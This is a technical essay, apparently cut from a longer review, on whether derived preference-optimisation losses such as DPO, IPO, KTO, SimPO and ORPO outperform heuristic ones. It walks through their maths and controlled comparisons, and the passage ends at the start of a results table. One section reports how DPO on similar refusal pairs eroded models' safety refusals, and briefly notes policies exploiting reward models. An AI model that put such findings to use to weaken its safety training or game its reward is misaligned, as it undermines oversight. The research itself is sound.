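# Does a principled derivation predict which alignment training methods work?

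## How language models are fine-tuned, and what counts as a principled derivation

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. It can then continue a text fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns it into an assistant. Training a model to behave as people want is called alignment, and researchers have developed many methods for it and continue to add more.

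Researchers arrive at these methods in two ways. To produce a derived method, a researcher writes down an objective, states some assumptions and works out, step by step, which loss or update follows. To produce a heuristic method, a researcher tries a loss because it looks sensible and keeps it because the scores improve. The method still counts as heuristic if somebody supplies a derivation afterwards. If derivations reliably picked out the methods that work, alignment researchers could sort ideas on paper before training any models. Whether they do is an empirical question, and readers need some knowledge of the standard pipeline to see what evidence would answer it.

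### From demonstrations to a reward

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for fine-tuning language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the company's GPT-3 model in three stages, a procedure now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. For a prompt $x$ and a contractor's response $y$, training lowers $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi$ is the policy, meaning the model treated as a probability distribution over responses. About 13,000 prompts were enough.

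Next the contractors compared responses instead of writing them. They ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, on some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so it makes sense to treat a preference as a probability. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, does this by giving each response a score $r$ and letting the difference in scores fix the odds:

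$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle.

A reward model is a network that learns to produce these scores from the pairs. Its loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the dataset. Minimising that loss amounts to maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the contractors' actual choices most probable. Lambert's textbook on these methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the correct loss but at first derived it incorrectly. The derivation maximised the probability of a single example and then jumped to the logarithmic loss. That step is valid for one pair but not for a dataset, because the logarithm of an average differs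 from the average of the logarithms. Lambert corrected the derivation after a reader noticed the error.

In the last stage the policy generates its own responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the policy towards higher scores. A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, though, and a policy that chases its scores without limit will find responses that score well and that people dislike. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which this stage began. The objective is

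$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence here is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Lambert explains that a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which leaves it less free to increase reward.

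Developers have since varied every part of this pipeline. For mathematics and programming, they often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer. Other methods drop both the reward model and reinforcement learning, and compute a loss directly from the preference pairs. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which rewrites reward learning and KL-penalized reinforcement learning as a single classification loss. DPO normally trains offline, on a fixed set of responses, while the InstructGPT pipeline ends with online training, on responses sampled from the policy as it learns.

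### The policy gradient

Online training needs a rule for turning scores into changes in the network's parameters $\theta$. The policy gradient supplies it. If $J(\theta)$ is the expected reward, then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $A$, the advantage, measures how much better a response is than the policy's average response to that prompt. In practice the developer samples some responses, makes the above-average ones more likely and makes the others less likely. The formula is a theorem. The identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns the gradient of an average, which nobody can compute over all possible responses, into an average that sampling can estimate. Subtracting the average reward for the prompt makes the estimate less noisy and leaves its expected direction alone,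 since $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero under the policy.

Because there is a theorem, anyone who changes the update can calculate the effect of the change. A gradient is biased if it does not point, on average, along the true gradient of the stated objective. The two dominant algorithms in this field both change the update. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses, estimates advantages with a second learned network, and stops the update for a token once its probability has moved too far in the intended direction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes the need for the second network by sampling several answers to each prompt, subtracting the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

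### Grades of derivation

So dividing methods into derived and heuristic is too coarse. Four grades work better: derived before testing, derived with added heuristic parts, heuristic, and heuristic with a later derivation.

The clearest case of a method derived before testing is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) defined a general objective that includes both RLHF and DPO as special cases. They identified a weakness in those cases, chose a different special case to avoid it, and derived a loss. They proved that the loss has a single optimum, provided that the data and the reference model cover the same responses. Their experiments used two to four abstract actions and no text. They left language models to future work, so IPO's later results on language models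 cannot have shaped the derivation.

InstructGPT is a derived method with heuristic parts. The reward-model loss follows from the Bradley-Terry model, and the policy gradient follows from the objective. But when Ouyang and colleagues trained on that objective, the model got worse at standard language benchmarks, so they mixed in gradients from the original pretraining text. This added a term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi(x)]$ to the objective. The term is heuristic even though it can be written as part of the objective, because they added it to repair an observed regression and the theory doesn't determine $\gamma$.

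Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) is an example of a heuristic method. DPO scores a response by the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, which is derived from the RLHF objective. ORPO uses the log odds, $\log\big(\pi/(1-\pi)\big)$, with no reference model. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) point out that this score doesn't come from a reinforcement learning objective in the way DPO's does, and say they include it in their comparison because of its empirical success.

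ORPO also contains a heuristic that was given a derivation later. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so long responses tend to get lower values than short ones regardless of quality. ORPO divides by the number of tokens. Gorbatovski and colleagues observe that this often makes training more stable, but that the result is no longer strictly a probability, so one minus it is no longer the chance of producing some other response. ORPO appeared in March 2024, and in June Pietquin, Geist and colleagues (2024) noted that supervised training already averages over tokens while preference losses are sensitive to length, and offered a principled derivation of the averaging. The grade therefore applies to a component as often as to a whole method, and one method can contain components of different grades.

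### What a derivation might predict

People who say that a derivation "predicts" success may mean different things. The strongest claim is that the derived method will beat its rivals. A narrower claim is that the derivation predicts the effect of changing a single component. A derivation may also predict how a method will fail without predicting how often that failure matters.

The work on IPO shows why these should be kept apart. Suppose people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ 80% of the time, but the dataset holds only one comparison between them, which $y$ won. The observed preference is then 100%, which under Bradley-Terry requires an infinite gap in scores. The DPO optimum therefore gives $y'$ a probability of zero for every value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty stops working. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with three actions, over ten random seeds. DPO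 converged on a single action at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

That is a specific and successful prediction about failure. The paper also concludes that these small experiments suffice to prove IPO better suited than DPO to learning from sampled preferences. This doesn't follow, because real training runs stop long before they reach the optimum, and the paper itself mentions early stopping as a way to limit the damage. A derivation can be right about a mechanism and still be a poor guide to which methods perform best. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned a set of preference losses that included IPO, every alternative did about as well as DPO or worse.

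Predictions about components are usually easier to test. ORPO and the related method ASFT add a supervised fine-tuning loss to their preference term, so that one stage of training does both jobs. The algebra of the odds score makes that addition look redundant. Since $\sigma\big(\log\frac{p}{1-p}\big) = p$, the preference term in ASFT already contains $-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$, which is the supervised loss, and a similar expansion holds for ORPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues inferred that both methods would do better with the supervised loss moved into its own stage. They ran the component test, changing this part and starting from the same data, and quality improved, so the algebra was useful even though neither method began with a derivation.

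### What a fair comparison needs

A derivation nearly always leaves some numbers to be set by tuning. DPO's derivation, for example, doesn't specify the learning rate. DPO came out in May 2023, but Lambert recounts that the first popular model trained with it, Zephyr-β, didn't appear until October, after people had worked out the right data and found that surprisingly low learning rates were needed. Researchers who tested DPO that June at ordinary learning rates might well have dismissed it, though it was later used to train Llama 3 Instruct.

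The largest study of this effect comes from outside language modelling. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained ten algorithms on 114 datasets of recorded behaviour, mostly from robot control and Atari games. Careful tuning changed the algorithms' ranking as well as their scores. On 49 shared datasets, Batch-Constrained Q-learning was ahead of Implicit Q-Learning under the settings recommended in the original papers, but fell behind it after tuning. Simple imitation of the data, often near the bottom of earlier leaderboards, was much more competitive.

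Giving each method the same number of trials doesn't ensure equal tuning, because a search range that suits one method may miss the best settings for another. Omi and colleagues checked whether the best 10% of runs clustered near the edges of the search range, which would suggest this problem, and found almost no such tendency. For language models, Gorbatovski and colleagues tested at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each loss. ORPO and ASFT originally had no $\beta$, so the researchers added one to each, and both methods improved once it was tuned.

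Tuning shows how well a method can perform, but measuring how much of its lead is luck takes several random seeds. The best of 24 settings will have won partly by luck, so it is preferable to test the winning settings on new seeds. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), a study of the optimisers used to train networks, gives both arms of a comparison the same seed, so that they start with the same parameters and see the data in the same order. This cancels much of the noise. Money still limits the number of seeds, and the study uses seven for its main comparison and one for some of the heavier stress tests.

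The competing methods must also start from the same model and train on the same data. Lambert considers the choice of preference loss far less important than either, so a small difference in data can easily outweigh the difference being studied. Even a single shared dataset may not be enough, because Omi and colleagues could get conflicting rankings of the same algorithms by choosing different subsets of their benchmarks, each about as large as the suites researchers normally use.

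The hardest condition to meet is a measure that suits the goal. Ouyang and colleagues wanted InstructGPT to be helpful, honest and harmless. They could not measure honesty by comparing the model's statements with its beliefs, because they had no way to read its beliefs. Instead they measured truthfulness, using a test of common misconceptions and a count of invented facts, and conceded that this captured only a small part of what they meant. Their labellers put helpfulness first when judging responses for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A proof about the training objective covers at most the judgements used in training. Most comparisons of preference losses report how often a judge, usually another language model, prefers one response to another, and winning such a comparison is weak evidence about honesty or safety.

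### Predictions made in advance

Even fair comparisons can mislead if readers see only the ones that came out well. Suppose twenty research groups each derive a new loss, the derivations have no bearing on performance, and one loss in five beats the baseline anyway. If groups publish only their wins, four papers appear, and a reader would conclude that derivations work every time. If all twenty groups had announced their predictions beforehand, the sixteen failures would also be on record.

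Derivations also leave more choices open than a finished paper suggests. The general objective behind IPO accepts any non-decreasing function of the preference probability. Tang, Guo and colleagues built a family of preference losses from a general class of convex functions, which includes DPO, IPO, an earlier loss called SLiC, and new variants. The framework helps explain how these losses relate, but because it yields all of them, it gives no reason to prefer one over another. Someone who already knows which loss worked best can look for the function that produces it. A derivation found that way deserves no credit for explaining that result, but it does deserve some if it correctly predicts a new case, such as the effect of removing a component or a failure that nobody had looked for.

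Committing in advance is a matter of degree. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* fixed its seeds before running the main comparisons, which rules out picking lucky seeds but doesn't commit anyone to an outcome. IPO comes closer to a real forecast, because the claim that it is better than DPO was published before anyone had tried it at scale. The toy experiments published with that claim add less evidence than they seem to, because the payoffs in one of them were chosen to bring out the contrast between the two methods, so it was bound to show one. The informative tests of IPO are those that other people later ran on language models.

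## What the derivations of preference losses prove and assume

DPO is the standard example of a derived method, and most later preference losses modify it. The algebra in its half-page derivation is sound, but several of the derivation's assumptions fail for real language models and preference datasets.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the RLHF objective, which is expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Take one prompt $x$, treat the reward $r$ as given, and let the policy be any probability distribution over responses. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

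$$\log Z(x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The normaliser $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one. It doesn't depend on the policy, so only the KL divergence is left to minimise, and it is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. At $\beta=0.1$, an extra 0.1 of reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

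Researchers already knew this formula, but it is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues used it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the term that nobody can compute cancels. Write $h(y)=\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the log-ratio of a response, which is positive if the policy makes the response more likely than the reference model does. The last step is maximum likelihood, exactly as for a reward model, with the policy in place of $\pi^*$:

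$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w) - \beta\,h(y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the rewriting loses nothing. Two rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and every such family of rewards contains one of the form $\beta h(y)$.

A gradient step on the loss raises $\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$ and lowers $\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, with a weight of $\sigma(\beta h(y_l)-\beta h(y_w))$. This weight is close to one for pairs that the policy still ranks badly and close to zero for pairs it has already separated. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the weight, so the derivation supplied at least one component that mattered in practice.

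### What the proof needs

DPO and RLHF arrive at the same ideal policy if four conditions hold:

- Bradley-Terry scores describe people's preferences.
- The data cover the responses that the policy could produce.
- The network can express the optimal policy.
- Training reaches the minimum of the loss.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that some finite reward fits the data best. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent their choices, but DPO and RLHF will misrepresent them in the same way. The Bradley-Terry condition is still needed to claim that the resulting policy is what people want.

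Incomplete coverage is a more serious problem. If there are three possible responses and the data compare only two of them, the loss fixes the ratio of those two responses' probabilities but does not constrain the probability of the third, so infinitely many policies reach the minimum. A typical preference dataset contains two responses per prompt, out of more possible responses than anyone could list.

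Training doesn't reach the minimum either. For a pair compared only once, the loss is minimized at an infinite gap between the log-ratios, and developers stop well short of that. The policy they get depends on the path that training took, which a theorem about the minimum doesn't describe.

### When the network cannot express the optimum

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines the derivation's assumption that the policy can set the probability of every response separately. In a real network, responses share parameters, so making one response more likely changes the probabilities of others.

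Each policy that the network can express has an implicit reward, $\beta h(y)$. These rewards form a thin surface in the space of all possible rewards, and the true reward usually lies off it. Statisticians call an estimator misspecified when the truth is outside the set of answers it can return. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO picks the point on the surface whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, as measured by a KL divergence that weights each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. DPO's answer therefore depends on which pairs the developer collected.

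They show how badly this can fail with an example of three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and assigns probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can raise A only by lowering B. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and people prefer A in 73% of them. DPO sets $\theta$ to match that figure. With $\beta=1$, this gives $\theta=1$ and probabilities of 67% for A, 24% for C, and only 9% for B, the best response. The average reward falls to about 1.85, from 2 under the reference model. If the comparisons had been mostly between A and B, $\theta$ would have been about −0.5 and the average reward would have risen to 2.2. RLHF with an accurate reward model would produce a negative $\theta$ in both cases, because its second stage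 maximises the reward itself.

DPO fails in this example even though the data are unlimited, the minimisation is exact, and the reference model covers every response. Good coverage therefore isn't enough to make it work.

Gopalan and colleagues then derive a fix called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every response in the training data, which can make up for the part of the true reward that the network can't express. A penalty restricts these numbers to directions that leave the RLHF optimum unchanged. They prove that when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference model, the minimum of the ideal version of the new loss is approximately the RLHF solution.

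It is unclear how much this problem matters for language models. The theorem applies because even a network with billions of parameters has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, but it doesn't establish how large the error is. AuxDPO beat DPO on every test that Gopalan and colleagues ran, but the extra numbers might also have helped by fitting mislabelled pairs that would otherwise have trained the network to prefer the wrong responses.

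### IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO

Other researchers have changed the DPO loss itself. IPO keeps the reference model and replaces the logistic function with a square:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to avoid the overfitting described earlier. Instead of Bradley-Terry scores, they use as the reward the probability that a response beats one drawn at random from the source of the data. This probability can't exceed one, so the KL penalty, weighted by $\tau$ instead of DPO's $\beta$, always has some effect. The closed-form optimum and the cancelling normaliser then work as they do for DPO, leaving a regression towards a fixed gap. If there are two equally likely responses and people always prefer the first, the IPO optimum gives it a probability of 62% at $\tau=1$ and 99.3% at $\tau=0.1$, while the DPO optimum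 gives it 100% at every $\beta$.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that, because IPO targets a fixed gap, a policy can reach zero loss on a pair and still give the rejected response a higher probability. At $\tau=0.1$ this happens if the reference model favours the rejected response by a factor of more than about 150. Whether this is a defect depends on how much one trusts the reference model, since the objective is designed to penalise moving away from it.

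KTO comes from psychology. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, build on the prospect theory of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, according to which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. KTO treats the log-ratio as the outcome, and needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response instead of a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(h(y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-h(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

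The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model.

This derivation has quite a few heuristic parts. Kahneman and Tversky's value function contains an exponent that makes training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues use a logistic curve instead. Computing $z_0$ properly would require sampling from the policy, so they estimate it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch, and they acknowledge that the estimate is biased. Loss aversion also more or less disappears. Kahneman and Tversky found that the median person weighs losses 2.25 times as much as gains, but KTO sets $\lambda_D=\lambda_U=1$ by default. When there are unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable ones equal or somewhat greater total weight, because that worked best on most benchmarks.

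Ethayarajh and colleagues' component tests support the shape of KTO's loss. Removing the reference point lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 4.0 points, and replacing the curve with the one implicit in DPO lowered it by 11.0. But these results are weak evidence for the psychological theory behind it. A logistic curve is flat at both ends, so KTO largely ignores examples that the model has already learned or is very far from learning. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the second kind are often mislabelled, so ignoring them would be useful however people feel about losses.

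SimPO removes the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, wanted the training score to match what happens when a model writes, since no reference model is present then. After DPO training, they found, only about half of the training pairs had a higher average log-probability for the preferred response than for the rejected one. Dividing by length stops the loss from favouring long responses. The margin $\gamma$, which requires the preferred response to win by a set amount, is an idea from the study of classifiers.

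SimPO began as a heuristic, and Çağatan and Akgün (2025) later derived part of it in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. The steps of the DPO derivation then produce SimPO's difference of log-probabilities. This amounts to DPO with a reference model that assigns every response the same probability. However, Çağatan and Akgün state that neither the division by length nor the margin follows from the derivation. Meng and colleagues found the division by length crucial, so the derivation leaves out a part that SimPO's performance depends on.

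Çağatan and Akgün also gave the derivation its first test on a new case, which it did not pass. If the entropy bonus explains SimPO, it might also work in online reinforcement learning. They trained three models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts. At a learning rate that suited the KL penalty, the runs with an entropy bonus soon exploited the reward model. Lower rates stabilised the smallest and largest models, but the smallest did about equally well without the bonus. However, they ran only one seed per setting, and SimPO's fixed dataset may give it some stability that online runs lack.

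ORPO, the heuristic method that scores responses by their odds, also does without a reference model. In the form that Meng and colleagues list, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\Big)$$

with $p(y)=\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)\big)$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. When $p$ is small, the odds $p/(1-p)$ nearly equal $p$, and the second term is close to SimPO's loss with $\beta=1$ and no margin. The two differ when $p$ is large. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 raises $\log p$ by 0.05 and the log odds by 0.75. Combining supervised and preference training in one stage, as ORPO does, doesn't require odds.

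### Likelihood displacement

The cancellation that makes DPO possible also creates its best-known weakness: the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so it can stay the same even when the preferred response becomes much less likely. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training has made the preferred response $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the rejected response $e^{1}\approx2.7$ times less likely. The log-ratios are +2 and −1, so the margin is $0.1\times3=0.3$ and the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3)\approx0.554$. If the log-ratios are instead −5 and −8, the margin and the loss are the same, although the preferred response has become about 150 times less likely and the rejected one about 3,000 times less likely.

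| Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | DPO loss | IPO loss ($\tau=0.1$) | KTO loss, both responses ($z_0=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 | 0.554 | 4 | 0.925 |
| −5 | −8 | 0.554 | 4 | 0.932 |

IPO doesn't distinguish the two cases either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this objection to both losses, which constrain the ratio between two responses but let each response move away from the reference model. KTO scores responses one at a time, so its loss does differ between the two cases, though here by less than 1%.

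This freedom would not exist under the conditions of the proof. If the data covered every response, the loss would fix the gap between every pair of log-ratios, and also their level, because probabilities must add up to one. With only two responses per prompt, both can lose probability to a third response that was never compared with any other.

Training can correctly make a preferred response less likely. At the RLHF optimum $h(y)=r(x,y)/\beta-\log Z(x)$, so a response should become less likely if its reward is low compared with what the reference model usually writes, even if it was preferred to something worse. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the loss improves. It calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic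 if it moves to much worse ones.

They first looked for it in the simplest setting they could construct, with one prompt and single-token answers. They trained three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and the preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every run. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

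This happens because a model represents each token as a vector, and training on a pair pushes the model along the difference between the preferred token's vector and the rejected one's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have a lot in common, and the subtraction cancels whatever they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No" and can happen to favour "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score to identify the pairs that make preferred responses lose probability during training. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. The score, CHES, is $\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$, and a high value means that the model represents the two responses similarly. One step of the derivation is heuristic, since they set a collection of coefficients to one after observing that most were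 positive. They then trained models on 512-pair groups with different scores, drawn from a standard preference dataset. For each model, the ranking of the groups by score perfectly matched their ranking by how much probability the preferred responses lost. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier researchers had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the losses. Unlike the derivation of DPO, which describes only the end point of training, the CHES derivation describes the path, and its prediction held in a test that could have contradicted it.

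The same mechanism can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two responses to each request, and trained the models with DPO to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so most pairs contained two similar responses, like "No" and "Never". Training lowered the refusal rate on the unsafe requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

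The simplest of several proposed repairs is to add a supervised loss on the preferred response, which stopped the fall in refusals. Razin and colleagues got a larger improvement by leaving the loss unchanged and training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025) offer a more principled repair in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. They rewrite the DPO loss as the sum of two terms. The first raises or lowers each response's probability according to how often it wins, and the second holds the policy near the reference model and requires no preference labels. Standard DPO estimates both terms from the labelled pairs alone. If the second term covered all possible responses, it would determine their absolute probabilities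 as well as the gaps between them. Guo and colleagues approximate this with little computation by treating all the unlabelled responses as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones.

### Vocabulary collapse

These losses can leave a model free to produce nonsense even when it ranks responses well. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses about driving, using a loss similar to SimPO's without the margin. The trained model put the best response first on 99.5% of 600 new lists. When asked to write, it repeated the fragment "textt" in almost every sample.

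Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a single vector. Training had shifted the model's final internal state in nearly the same direction at every position, for all prompts, in both preferred and rejected responses. In the four collapsed runs they examined, this shift lowered the log-probabilities of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 per token but changed the gap between them by no more than 2.7 in an average list. A loss that depends on the gap barely changes under such a shift. The model's output layer, however, converts the shift into a higher score for one token, until that token scores highest at every position. Adding the vector to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while adding random vectors of the same length did not. Of 17 base models they trained in this way, 14 collapsed within six times the original training budget.

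Standard DPO developed the same kind of shift but did not collapse, even at three times the budget. When Li and colleagues added a reference model, which DPO's derivation provides, to their ranking loss, the model still collapsed. They attribute the difference to how large a gap per token each loss requires before it stops widening it. DPO sums the log-ratios of all the tokens, so for responses of 200 tokens and $\beta=0.1$, an average gap of 0.15 per token is enough for a margin of 3. SimPO averages over tokens, and with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ it needs a gap of 2 per token for the same margin. Only the sum follows from DPO's derivation, so the derived component was safer here, although the derivation does not give this reason for using it.

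SimPO did collapse on Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 when Li and colleagues trained all the parameters from a base model for three times the budget. A supervised loss on the preferred response did not prevent this collapse, though it had protected refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments. Developers don't normally use SimPO this way. Under the official recipe, which starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, the shift grew but SimPO did not collapse.

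### One loss, several derivations

DPO's loss fits more than one theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues recover its optimum from their general objective, ΨPO, by choosing $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ and assuming Bradley-Terry preferences. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO and PPO's clipped loss both belong to a family they call human-aware losses, which apply a value function to gains and losses around a reference point. DPO's success is therefore not evidence for RLHF alone or for prospect theory alone.

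The same starting point can also lead to different losses. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) starts with the RLHF objective, drops its entropy term, and maximises the likelihood of a good output summed over possible responses. The resulting gradient raises the probability of both responses in a pair, but raises the preferred one more, whereas DPO's gradient lowers the probability of the rejected one. The paper then adds a margin, a normalisation across each batch, and a term modelled on DPO's loss, none of which its principle requires.

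Two different constructions share the name ΨPO, and both lead to the IPO loss. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents ΨPO as a convex function of the scaled gap between log-ratios and obtains IPO from $\Psi(z)=(z-1)^2$. In the original, $\Psi$ acts on the preference probability and must never decrease, which rules out the squared function, and IPO comes from $\Psi(q)=q$.

Because so many principles are available, the fact that a loss can be derived from one is weak evidence for it. How much of the loss the derivation determines is more informative. DPO's derivation determines the logistic curve, the reference model and the sum over tokens, and leaves only $\beta$ open, so researchers can test each of those parts by changing it. The entropy derivation of SimPO leaves open both the division by length and the margin, so fewer experimental results could count against it.

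Competing accounts of DPO also lead to different changes to it. Prospect theory led to KTO, the geometric argument to AuxDPO, and the two-term rewriting to the method of Guo and colleagues. Each group reports that its method matches or beats DPO, so these results don't show which diagnosis is correct. A better test would be to check for effects that follow from only one diagnosis. For example, if DPO suffers because networks can't express the optimal policy, AuxDPO's advantage should shrink as networks grow. Gopalan and colleagues found that AuxDPO beat DPO on one benchmark by 29 points with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and by 18 points with an 8-billion-parameter one, but on another benchmark its lead was about 6 points with both.

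## Controlled comparisons of preference losses

Nearly every paper that introduces a preference loss reports that the loss beats DPO in the paper's own experiments. Meng and colleagues, for instance, found that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares a system's answers to 805 questions with fixed reference answers. Four later studies each ran many losses through a single pipeline. They include both derived and heuristic losses, so they offer a more direct test of whether the derived ones do better.

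### Eight losses with similar tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days for their comparison. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 208,000 conversations and then on 61,000 preference pairs. The tuning was not perfectly equal, since they tried only one learning rate for SimPO in these runs. They also trained Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, where they scored responses by checking the answer instead of using a judge.

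| Loss | Form | AlpacaEval 2 (8B) | Arena-Hard (8B) | Mathematics (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
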